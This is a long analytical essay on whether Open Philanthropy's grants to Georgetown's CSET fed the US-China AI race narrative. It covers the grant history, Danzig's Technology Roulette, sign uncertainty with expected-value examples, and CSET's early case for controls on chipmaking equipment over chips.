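# Did Open Philanthropy's funding of Georgetown's CSET strengthen the US-China AI competition narrative?

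## CSET, its funder and the question

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Its staff study how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect national and international security, and write mainly for people in government. Georgetown founded CSET in January 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that feared advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Much of the centre's research covers China's AI companies, engineers, military purchases and dependence on foreign computer chips.

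Critics say that Open Philanthropy, by paying for this work, contributed to a rivalry between the United States and China that makes an AI catastrophe more likely. Defenders answer that CSET corrected exaggerated fears of China and brought people who take AI risk seriously into government.

### The centre and the foundation

CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. Georgetown University's launch announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, placed the centre in the university's Walsh School of Foreign Service. In the announcement, Matheny said that demand for policy analysis on AI had grown much faster than supply.

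Jason Matheny described three streams of research in a launch interview, Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*. The first would compare countries' strength in AI by their investment, publications, data and hardware. The second would study how trade and workforce policy should deal with talent and the theft of knowledge. The third would examine AI alongside other strategic technologies, and how competing nations could avoid accidents and miscalculation. He wanted the United States to compete effectively "while also cooperating internationally on issues of safety and security and ethics".

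The centre specialises in data. CSET's *Who We Are* reports nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, and the staff also translate foreign documents on AI into English. Some research topics come from policymakers' questions and others from the staff. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, the centre does not advocate for policies or lobby for specific actions, though its publications may include researchers' assessments of what would promote security interests. The distinction is narrow, because a researcher can publish the conclusion that a certain trade rule would serve American security, and CSET would not count that as advocacy.

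Within about three years CSET had more than 50 full-time staff. CSET (2026) says it quickly became the world's largest AI policy research organisation, with teams on biotechnology, cybersecurity, the workforce and AI governance as well as military AI and Chinese technology transfer. Dewey Murdick, its original director of data science, later led the centre until September 2025, when Helen Toner took over (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she helped to found CSET.

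Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after most of the events in dispute. It says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also funds work on global health and farm animal welfare, and it began working on AI safety in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, write that the organization worries about people using AI to build biological weapons or entrench authoritarian rule, humans losing control of AI agents, and military change so fast that a crisis escalates by accident. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, a security think tank, because it expected government decisions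 to shape how AI turned out and thought security officials were too focused on technological superiority to pay attention to accidents. Its funding for CSET eventually exceeded $100 million.

### Chips, export controls and race dynamics

An AI chip is a processor that does the calculations of AI systems quickly and cheaply but is less suited to other work. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. An AI chip runs many calculations at once, whereas an ordinary processor runs them largely in sequence. It also uses less precise numbers, which require fewer transistors. CSET's *AI Chips* estimates that AI chips are tens to thousands of times more efficient than ordinary processors at running AI algorithms, and that a thousandfold gain equals 26 years of normal improvement in ordinary processors.

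Chatbot developers use thousands of these chips in data centres. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in computing power for training AI has come from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. If that is right, about two thirds of the growth came from more and better chips, which a foreign supplier could withhold.

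Chipmaking equipment means the machines in a chip factory, such as those that print circuit patterns onto silicon with light (lithography), lay down thin films of material or etch material away. American, Dutch and Japanese firms together control the market, which makes the equipment a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain held by so few countries or firms that they can cut others off. A government can withhold chips to limit the computing power another country can buy, or withhold the equipment to limit the chips that country can learn to make.

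Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign countries. In the United States they cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. A Commerce Department bureau keeps a list of controlled items and another, the Entity List, of foreign organisations it considers a security concern. Companies need a licence to ship controlled items to organisations on the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how a 2020 change extended the rules to any firm in the world that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. American sales of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to a peak of $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022, the year Washington imposed broad controls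 on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to cut safety work because each fears that the other will get ahead. Suppose two developers both want six more months to test a system. If each expects the other to release immediately, each has a reason to skip the tests, and both end up with less safety than either wanted. Coefficient Giving describes a related problem among private firms, in which the company at the frontier is rewarded immediately for a new capability, while the risks are distant and fall largely on other people.

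*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that an AI race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. If talk of a race can weaken safety even when there is no race, a think tank's choice of words matters, and those who spread such talk bear some responsibility for the result.

### Three claims that critics run together

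Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* makes the usual charge against CSET. It treats CSET as part of the network of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. It accuses such think tanks of pushing a "hawkish anti-China agenda" by casting AI as a new arms race, and says the October 2022 chip controls showed signs of CSET's direction. The article presents hostility to China, belief in an arms race and support for chip controls as one position, but a person can hold one of these views without the others. The same is true of the three versions of the "narrative" that critics have in mind.

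The mildest claim is that China is a strategic competitor in AI. It becomes the competition narrative when staying ahead of China is the main aim of policy. It has been close to official doctrine for years. The Congressional Research Service reports that since 2018 the US government has used export controls to sustain the American lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's progress, citing Chinese policies that turn commercial technology to military use. Open Philanthropy also came to hold a version of this view. Berger and Oehlsen write that it is very important for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. A person can believe this without believing that the competition has a finish line or that safety rules are dispensable.

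The race-to-AGI narrative is the much stronger claim that both countries are racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that the first to develop it will gain lasting dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects prominent examples. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones.

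Sources disagree about whether the US and China are in an AI race. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that one had begun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places the real race among companies based mostly in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that if the narrative takes hold, a China that is not racing may feel compelled to start, so a false claim of a race could make itself true.

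A third claim is that the United States must speed up and avoid regulation at home. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that officials and AI firms use the language of national security to hold back domestic rules and reduce international initiatives to toothless statements of principle.

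Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A report on Chinese military purchasing may support the view that China is a competitor, but it gives no reason to think that Beijing is racing to AGI, and even less reason to oppose safety testing in California. Even people who agree that America should stay ahead disagree about chip exports. The Congressional Research Service describes one camp that wants to lift controls on advanced chips so that American firms stay competitive and Chinese buyers stay dependent on them, and another that thinks this would give China the chips it lacks. Race language does not always come with tight export controls. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, and the following month it approved the sale of certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China.

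### Four questions in place of one

Asking whether Open Philanthropy's money "strengthened" the narrative bundles together several claims that need separate tests:

1. Did CSET's work carry the narrative, and if so, which version?
2. Did the work change policy or opinion?
3. Would the same have happened without it?
4. Was the effect good or bad for safety?

The question about content is harder than it looks because CSET's work is easy to quote selectively. CSET had published more than 120 reports by the time it announced its enlarged grant, enough for either side to find a sentence that suits its case. A fair assessment should be based on what is typical of the reports, and it should separate description, such as measuring China's AI research, from recommendation, such as telling Congress to outpace it.

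Influence is harder to establish. CSET points to citations of its work by the White House and the National Security Commission on AI, and to former staff in government posts. A citation shows that somebody found a report useful, but it may have been used to support a decision already made. Former staff may be applying CSET's ideas in government, or may have held the same views before joining CSET.

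The answer also depends on what would have happened if CSET had not been funded. Washington began to tighten controls on semiconductors in 2018, before CSET existed, so the centre cannot have started that policy. It could still have affected when later controls came, which goods they covered or how well they worked. Even if CSET made a difference, Open Philanthropy's money may not have, because another donor might have paid for something similar. Donors that have given CSET at least $1 million include Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation.

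Answering the other questions would not settle whether CSET's work made the world safer. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written when he ran Open Philanthropy's grants in this field, Muehlhauser calls this difficulty "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. His example is that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might raise it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. The same doubt applies to an American lead in AI. A longer lead could give developers time for caution, but the effort to secure it could provoke China and make agreements harder. CSET could therefore have strengthened the competition narrative and still made the world safer, or corrected many errors about China and still helped bring about a harmful policy.

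These questions need different kinds of evidence. Publications and testimony show what CSET told its readers, and participants can explain what they meant, though they have reputations to protect. The best evidence of influence comes from process tracing, which follows one decision step by step and checks what each explanation predicts at each step. The counterfactual requires comparing CSET with other people and institutions that promoted the same ideas, especially those active before 2019. Formal models and survey experiments test whether rivalry weakens safety in general, and the record of the export controls shows what one set of policies did. Both help in judging whether the effect was good or bad, but neither can establish that CSET caused it. Grant records show what the funder intended and which harms it foresaw, but not what its money achieved.

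## What Open Philanthropy paid for and what it feared

Open Philanthropy made four grants to CSET between January 2019 and August 2021. It explained the first in detail, including what could go wrong, and wrote only a few sentences about each of the others.

### The four grants

| Awarded | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Launch of CSET |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not given | General support |
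| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | General support |
| August 2021 | $3,330,000 | Three years | Project on risky research in the biosciences |
| **Total** | **$105,250,000** | | |

The first three grants came from the foundation's programme on risks from advanced AI, and Luke Muehlhauser handled all of them. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University*, the page on the 2019 award, describes the grant as large by the foundation's standards, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. The January 2021 grant was general support, which a grantee may spend on anything within its mission. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* also lists the $38.92 million award as general support. The fourth grant came from the biosecurity programme, and Open Philanthropy restricted it to one project on biological research that could also be used to cause harm.

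The two August grants account for the $42 million increase that CSET announced that year. The total excludes $239,061 that Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, because the foundation did not name CSET as the recipient.

Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, based on an interview with Muehlhauser soon after CSET's launch, put Open Philanthropy's giving on AI risk up to then at just over $110 million. The CSET grant made up about half of that.

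### The argument behind the first grant

Open Philanthropy thought security officials cared too much about technological superiority. To support this view, it endorsed *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Danzig starts with deterrence, the usual reason for wanting better weapons than an opponent. Deterrence can persuade an enemy who expects to lose not to attack, but it can't prevent accidents, because nobody intends them. Danzig expects new military technologies to cause accidents because they are complex, opaque and untried, and because they interact with each other. He also expects sabotage and "emergent effects", which arise from a whole system and cannot be found in any single part. He cites the First World War as an emergent effect of the way states had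 adapted to new technology.

Danzig then argues that rivals usually copy an invention soon after it appears and may spend less on safety than the United States does. Each American advance therefore tends to put dangerous technology into less careful hands. He concludes that progress towards superiority should be expected to raise the risk of losing control. He compares the process to loading more and more bullets into revolvers held to humanity's head, any of which could go off by accident.

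Danzig's remedies are modest. He has little faith in keeping "humans in the loop" of automated operations. He wants the military to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to design systems that recover well from failure. He also wants the United States to work with its opponents on accident reporting, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties. He accepts the country's reasons for seeking superiority and does not ask it to stop. An official could agree with the whole report and still compete with China, but more carefully.

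Open Philanthropy applied this argument to AI. It wrote that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make accidents and emergent effects much worse. Its examples of emergent effects included arms-race dynamics and first strikes by a country that fears losing its weapons if it waits. It wanted policymakers to take these dangers seriously, and it considered Matheny unusually attentive to them.

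Open Philanthropy had paid for the work by Danzig that it cited to show that Washington cared too much about superiority, so the citation adds little support for that diagnosis. In 2017 it gave CNAS $260,000 so that Danzig could revise and publish a manuscript already in draft, hold a workshop and give speeches. Helen Toner, later of CSET, was the officer in charge of that grant. Open Philanthropy then added $400,352 so that Danzig could keep presenting the ideas to American officials and to security leaders abroad. This funding is much better evidence of Open Philanthropy's motives. For more than a year before CSET opened, it had been paying someone to tell the military that superiority would not bring safety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it founded CSET to promote an arms race.

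### The risks it listed, and one it did not

Open Philanthropy named four risks. It might be too early to give useful advice, because so little was known about advanced AI. CSET might draw attention to AI as a security issue and lead to premature regulation. Matheny might leave, in which case the foundation "would need to reconsider" its support. Finally, any new organisation would face unforeseen problems.

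This list does not include the possibility that CSET would itself feed rivalry with China. The foundation treated an arms race as one of the dangers CSET would help reduce, and did not discuss how a think tank for security officials might make one more likely. The page mentions China only in the founding team's biographies. William Hannas had been a leading analyst of Chinese science and technology at the Central Intelligence Agency, Toner had studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked at the Pentagon on strategic stability between the United States, Russia and China. CSET's first goal was to assess technology around the world, with a particular focus on "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities". In 2019 that plainly included China, so the foundation knew it was paying for research on a rival.

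Open Philanthropy also came close to seeing how its grant could increase rivalry with China. It worried that CSET would get officials to think about AI in terms of security, and that they would then regulate too soon or in the wrong way. Rivalry could grow through the same shift in thinking. The foundation described the risk broadly, as "heavy government involvement in, and especially regulation of, AI", which would include export controls on AI chips. But its concern was the effect on AI developers, and it wrote nothing about the government going too far against China.

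The omission is only weak evidence that the foundation overlooked the risk of CSET inflaming relations with Beijing. CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication, and a centre seeking the Pentagon's trust was unlikely to welcome a public warning about that risk. The foundation may have discussed it privately and left it out. Funders also tend to publish the risks they think they can manage.

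Three months after the grant, *Foreign Affairs* published an article by Paul Scharre of CNAS. It mainly argued that the real danger to each country was that "the perception of a race" would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems (CNAS 2019). Open Philanthropy made two grants to CNAS for Scharre's work in 2020, according to the list in Muehlhauser's post on AI governance. By the time it renewed CSET's funding in 2021, Open Philanthropy had very probably met the argument that talk of a race can be harmful in itself.

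### The renewal after Matheny left

One of the listed risks, Matheny's departure, soon came about. He was still running CSET when the foundation made its $8 million grant in January 2021. On 8 March the centre announced that he was taking senior technology posts at the White House, as Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reported, and Dewey Murdick became interim director. Five months later, Open Philanthropy gave CSET $38.92 million, by far the largest of the renewals. It published a single paragraph about the grant, which mentioned neither Matheny's departure nor any risks.

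The foundation had promised only to reconsider, and it may have done so and been satisfied. It had reason to be, since Murdick and Toner had been at CSET from the start, and losing the director to the White House partly served CSET's stated goal of preparing people for important policy jobs. But the 2019 case for funding CSET had rested heavily on that director's rare mix of government experience and concern about technological risk. By August 2021 the foundation was willing to put nearly $39 million into CSET without him, and it did not explain publicly what had replaced that safeguard.

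When Open Philanthropy made its first grant in 2019, nobody could have known what CSET would publish. By the time it renewed its support in August 2021, it could judge the centre by its reports, including early research on the supply chain for AI chips. If it had believed that this work was feeding a dangerous rivalry, it could have stopped funding CSET or limited the money to safer subjects. Instead, it gave general support. This does not show that it approved of every report, since a funder can like an organisation's work as a whole and still dislike some of it. But the foundation cannot be defended on the grounds that it did not know what kind of work it was funding.

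CSET's Murdick went further in The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, where he called the first grant "basically a risk" and the renewal "a huge tangible validation" of CSET's effect on policy. His account of the funder's motives calls for some caution because he was speaking as a grantee with good news to announce.

### A grant that could help or harm

In a footnote to the 2020 post, Muehlhauser showed with invented numbers how much sign uncertainty can matter to a funder.

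Take a grant of $1 million with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is the average result over many such grants:

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000.

Now take a second grant of the same size. The chance of a large benefit is still 40%, but there is a 20% chance of an equally large harm and a 40% chance of no effect:

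(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000.

The second grant is twice as likely to do good as to do harm, but it is worth only half as much as the first. A foundation that requires a minimum benefit per dollar might fund only the first.

Open Philanthropy had justified the CSET grant as an excellent bet under "hits-based giving", an approach borrowed from venture capital in which a funder accepts many failures to get a few great successes. This works well when a failed grant loses only money. Muehlhauser pointed out that a funder using this approach can accept far fewer failures that do damage. Of the four risks the foundation listed for CSET, it described only premature regulation as harm to the world. Two others were ways the centre might achieve little, and the fourth, Matheny's departure, was a reason to reconsider the grant.

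Suppose, for illustration, that CSET had a 40% chance of lowering the risk of a dangerous race by 100 units and a 20% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected value is 20 units, as in Muehlhauser's second case. If the possible harm were twice as large as the possible benefit, the expected value would be zero, and at three times as large it would be −20. The size of the possible harm therefore matters as much as whether CSET was more likely to help than to hurt. There is some reason to fear that the possible harm was large, because a rival that has started racing in response may not stop when the first country does. The possible benefit could also have been large, if CSET's advice had helped to prevent an accident or a war, but nobody has good estimates of either.

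CSET also differs from the example because a think tank that publishes hundreds of reports can do good and harm at the same time, by making officials both more careful about accidents and more eager to outpace China. If the two effects are independent and have the same chances as before, both occur in 8% of cases and cancel out, and the expected value is still 20 units. But when both occur, a critic and a defender could each point to a real effect of the same grant.

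Muehlhauser's way around the problem was to fund work that would be useful whichever policies turned out to be right. The post lists CSET under training and advice for governments on issues "such as great power technology competition". The reasoning is that better information should lead to better decisions on average, even if the funder does not yet know which ones.

I find this only partly convincing, because it holds only if the people receiving the information want roughly the right things. Open Philanthropy itself complained in 2019 that security officials were too focused on superiority, and an official with that aim can use an accurate report on China's weak points to pursue superiority more effectively. The foundation was relying on CSET to change what officials wanted as well as what they knew. We can judge whether CSET tried to do so from what it published.

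### Who chose the research

According to Inside Philanthropy, Matheny, not the foundation, came up with the concept for CSET, and Muehlhauser summed up the funder's theory as paying great people in the field and expecting things to go better as a result. In CSET's announcement of the 2021 money, Murdick said that it freed researchers from short-term deliverables and that experts shaped the agenda. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the centre's approach as "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives".

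The form of the grants supports most of this. A funder can restrict a grant to a particular study, as Open Philanthropy did with its biosecurity grant. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists another restricted grant, $3 million in 2022 for CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. About 97% of Open Philanthropy's money came without such a restriction. It still came with limits. Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, told The Hoya that the funder trusted the centre to carry out the mission stated in the grant agreement. But a mission leaves many choices to the centre, and these records show no sign that the foundation asked for any report on chips or China, or saw one before publication.

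Open Philanthropy had other kinds of influence. It chose to back a team with many former intelligence and defence officials, who were always likely to study foreign rivals. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, became CSET's director of strategy and also ran a programme there that, according to CSET, made several million dollars' worth of grants for technical research. Most importantly, CSET depended on Open Philanthropy's money. CSET (2023) lists Open Philanthropy as giving more than $100 million and no other donor as giving more than $6 million. Even if every other donor gave the most that its bracket allows, Open Philanthropy supplied more than 80% of the money. Staff who depend so heavily on one funder do not need instructions to know that it cares about AI, or to avoid work that would embarrass it. This kind of influence rarely leaves evidence, and I have seen none that it changed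 any particular report.

Because the foundation took a hands-off approach, critics cannot use the grants to show that it ordered a hard line on China. It also gave up the power to make sure CSET's work reflected its worries about arms races, so defenders cannot cite those worries as proof that the work did.

Open Philanthropy also funded work on cooperation directly. In September 2021, a month after the large CSET renewal, it gave CNAS $101,187 for a group of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for ways of preventing miscalculation over military AI, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security*. This was close to what Danzig had recommended. The CSET renewal was about 385 times as large. That ratio is a poor measure of the foundation's priorities, because a working group costs far less than a centre with 50 staff and the foundation had other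 grants on AI governance. Still, the much larger grant went to an institution that advised a single government.

### The money since 2021

The 2021 grants were meant to fund CSET through 2025. In CSET's report for 2023, Murdick said the centre would diversify its funding in 2024, and its next two annual reports list new funders.

CSET's report for 2024 still lists Open Philanthropy alone in the top bracket, which is now "$10,000,000+" instead of "$100,000,000+". Only the label changed, since both lists cover gifts over several years and the foundation's past grants would put it in either bracket. Newcomers on the 2024 list include Microsoft, Google Research and the Frontier Model Forum AI Safety Fund.

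CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists only gifts made in 2025. Google.org and Craig Falls, an individual donor, gave at least $1 million each. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave between $100,000 and $999,999, as did the Hewlett Foundation and two others. Nvidia, whose chips are the main target of American export controls, gave less than $15,000, as did Richard Danzig. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is not on the list under either name.

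The foundation's absence from the list does not show that it had dropped CSET or come to regret the rivalry. CSET may count a multi-year grant only in the year it was awarded, which would leave out payments made in 2025. The two sides may have been between agreements, or CSET may have wanted to rely less on one donor, as Murdick had said. The September 2026 version of the centre's funding policy still lists Open Philanthropy as its only donor above $10 million, but that list includes old gifts, so it is not evidence of a new one. As far as I can trace, the August 2021 grants are the last that either side has made public, and neither has announced a renewal in 2026 or an end to the relationship.

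What the foundation should answer for depends partly on when CSET did the work. The foundation's money paid for most of CSET's work up to and including the chip controls of October 2022, and probably for a good part of it through 2025, since a centre can spend a grant long after receiving it. Nobody outside the two organisations can yet say how much, if any, of CSET's work from 2026 onwards Coefficient Giving is funding.

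## CSET's case for controlling chips and chipmaking equipment

CSET took a position on chips in the month it opened. The US Commerce Department had asked which emerging technologies it should put under export control, and the centre's director replied on 10 January 2019. Matheny (2019) advised against controls on most AI software, which is easy to copy and hard to define in law. He also advised against controls on AI chips, at least for now, and thought chipmaking equipment was a much better target.

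Matheny presented the letter as a review of options, but he clearly favoured one. He mentioned an ongoing project on AI exports, but CSET had only just opened and could hardly have reached this view through its own research. The founders probably brought it with them. Over the next two years, CSET's staff added data, cost estimates and legal detail, and kept the letter's main conclusion.

### From computing power to a chokepoint

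CSET's argument starts with the cost of computing. Saif Khan, a research fellow at the centre, wrote most of its early reports on semiconductors. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) reported that the computation needed to train leading AI systems had doubled every few months since 2012. Training the best systems at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cost between $5 million and $100 million, and computing made up nearly 30% of OpenAI's costs in 2017.

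How much computing a developer gets for its money depends on its chips. Khan combined two advantages. Chips made with the newest manufacturing technology were at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar older chips over a typical three-year life. Chips designed for AI were another 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as ordinary processors at training AI systems. Multiplying the two gives a range:

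10 × 10 = 100 times at the low end, and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 times at the high end.

The larger number applies to training AI on old general-purpose processors, which few developers would do. A country without access to new chips would more likely use older AI chips, which carry a much smaller penalty.

Very few companies can make the newest chips. The industry names each generation of chips by the nominal size of a transistor in nanometres (nm), so a smaller number means a newer chip. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted the firms that could make each generation or planned to. They found 94 at 180 nm (mass-produced from 1999), 20 at 32 nm (2009) and only three at 5 nm (2020). The three were Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and America's Intel, which could not yet make 5 nm chips. A factory for the newest chips cost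 more than $10 billion, so only a company with enormous sales could hope to earn that back. Chinese firms owned 15.2% of the world's chipmaking capacity, but only 3% once Khan and Flynn gave more weight to newer generations.

These factories depend on an even smaller group of suppliers. Equipment accounts for up to 80% of the cost of building one. Matheny put the American share of the equipment market at 47%, the Japanese share at 30% and the Dutch share at just over 17%, or about 94% in total. China made about 2% of the world's equipment, according to Khan and Flynn. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Acting together, the American, Japanese and Dutch governments could therefore stop China from building advanced chip factories.

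To find chokepoints that are hard to get round, Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, looked for goods that are physical and hard to steal, expensive, dependent on know-how that engineers learn on the job, and available from few suppliers. Chipmaking equipment meets all of these conditions. American firms hold 96% of the market for chip-design software, but it doesn't meet them all because customers can pirate it.

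The best evidence that the chokepoint works is the case of one Chinese company, Fujian Jinhua, which Khan (2020) described in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*. The memory chip maker had just built a $6 billion plant when the US government put it on the Entity List in 2018 over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American firm Micron. Staff from the American equipment maker Applied Materials left the plant the same day. Engineers from two other American suppliers and from ASML soon followed, and Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

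Fujian Jinhua was still installing its machines, however, and a factory already running is harder to stop. In his 2021 report, Khan acknowledged that Chinese factories were stockpiling equipment and that imported machines might take years to fall into disrepair. Evidence in an endnote to the report weakens Matheny's view that such large, fragile machines would be difficult to smuggle. The Central Intelligence Agency estimated in 1986 that the Soviet Union had spent $2 billion since the early 1970s on more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 factories. The agency also thought that the Soviet lag in chips, then eight or nine years, would have been another decade longer without Western technology. Khan concluded that the controls on the Soviet Union could have succeeded with stricter enforcement.

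### Withholding the machines, selling the chips

CSET's early reports recommended that the United States and its allies stop selling China the machines for making advanced chips but keep selling the chips themselves to most Chinese buyers. Jacobin's article on effective altruism treats the chip controls of October 2022 as a sign of CSET's direction, but those controls differed from what the early reports recommended.

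Banning chip exports to China limits its computing power immediately, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Banning equipment exports doesn't reduce China's current computing power, but it makes it harder for the country to do without imported chips later.

Matheny used the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer, to illustrate the danger of banning chips alone. American controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, so China used processors of its own design, and for two years the machine was the fastest in the world. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the Chinese industry gained about as much, along with technical experience.

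In February 2020, CSET researcher Carrick Flynn expanded Matheny's letter into a report, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. He repeated the TaihuLight example and added that a Chinese factory may have made the processors with imported equipment. Matheny had said only that chips were not "currently" a desirable target. Flynn argued that chip controls would work only if controls on equipment came first. Until then, he would accept narrow limits on particular uses, such as weapons, and particular users, such as the Chinese military.

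*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) appeared in the same month. One of its five authors, Tarun Chhabra, later worked in the Biden White House. The paper proposed ten ways for the United States to work with its allies on AI, the third of which was "Exploit hardware chokepoints". It called for export controls that would make China more likely to remain dependent on imported AI chips, and suggested working with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands.

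Two months later Khan and Flynn made the fullest case for keeping China dependent, in a paper that CSET published with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Their first priority was restricting lithography equipment that could make chips at 45 nm or newer. Exporters already needed licences to sell this equipment to China, but governments usually granted them. Khan and Flynn wanted governments to stop doing so. They estimated that equipment controls could reduce China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% when weighted for quality. They still wanted companies to sell China chips for peaceful commercial purposes, so that Chinese buyers would have less reason to turn to domestic factories.

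Khan and Flynn expected equipment makers to lose little in the long run, because the world would need as many chips as before and factories elsewhere would buy the machines that China could not. This is plausible if other countries build the factories, but Khan later conceded that equipment makers would lose money at first, partly because Chinese subsidies had been encouraging extra purchases.

The policy was milder than a ban on chips, but Khan and Flynn wrote that it would effectively end China's hope of competing in advanced chip production for the foreseeable future. *AI Chips*, the technical report Khan wrote with Alexander Mann in the same month, was less blunt. It said in its summary only that the concentration of the supply chain in the United States and a few allied democracies gave them an opportunity to use export controls. In the accompanying policy brief, Khan estimated that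 a joint effort could keep China from making the best AI chips for at least a decade.

In August 2020 CSET published a simpler account of why hardware matters, *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (Buchanan, 2020). Buchanan described machine learning as computing power running algorithms that learn from data. This framework does not by itself favour export controls, but Matheny and Flynn had already argued that algorithms spread too easily to control, and Flynn thought most datasets were poor targets as well. That left computing power as the part of the triad a government could most easily withhold.

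Khan's October 2020 report mostly described the rules already in force. American officials had approved most licences for sales to China, and exports of chipmaking equipment to China had grown mainly because the list of controlled goods covered less of that equipment than before. GPUs were not on the list, although exporters still needed a licence to sell them to certain Chinese organisations. This information was useful and neutral, and it also showed anyone who wanted tighter controls where the gaps were.

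### The 2021 plan and its limits

Khan brought these ideas together in January 2021, in a plan with three goals. The first was to slow China's construction of chip factories by withholding equipment, materials and some software. The second, a fallback if the first failed, was to slow China's progress in designing chips. If either worked, China would still need imported chips, and the United States and its allies could pursue the third goal, controlling who in China received them.

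The allies would have to decide how old a generation of chipmaking equipment to withhold. Khan compared four cut-offs:

| Equipment withheld | Cost of using chips older than the cut-off, compared with 5 nm chips | Projected Chinese equipment spending affected in 2021 | Gross margin lost by equipment firms over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and newer | 25 times | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
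| 28 nm and newer | 13 times | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm and newer | 5 times | $1.1 billion | $920 million |
| 5 nm and newer | Less than 2 times | None | Minimal |

Gross margin is a firm's sales revenue minus the direct cost of making the goods. Khan suggested that governments make up the losses with research funding, which would also help persuade allies to join. He called 45 nm the boldest option but thought that a cut-off at 28 nm or 16 nm would stay effective for longer, since China already had many 40 nm production lines.

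To estimate roughly what these cost penalties could mean for AI, suppose an American and a Chinese developer have equal budgets, and the computation used by leading systems doubles every four months. If the Chinese developer pays five times as much for computing, it is about 2.3 doublings, or roughly nine months, behind. At 25 times the cost, the delay is about 19 months. Either gap would widen as the leaders moved to newer chips, but a government willing to pay the extra cost could shorten it.

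But the Chinese developer would face no such delay as long as it could still import the newest chips. Khan wanted to refuse chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and anyone working with the Chinese military, but to permit most other sales, partly for commercial reasons. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Beijing spent $15 billion a year subsidising its own industry. Nvidia earned 24% of its revenue in China. Khan warned that broad chip controls could severely and irreparably harm the American industry.

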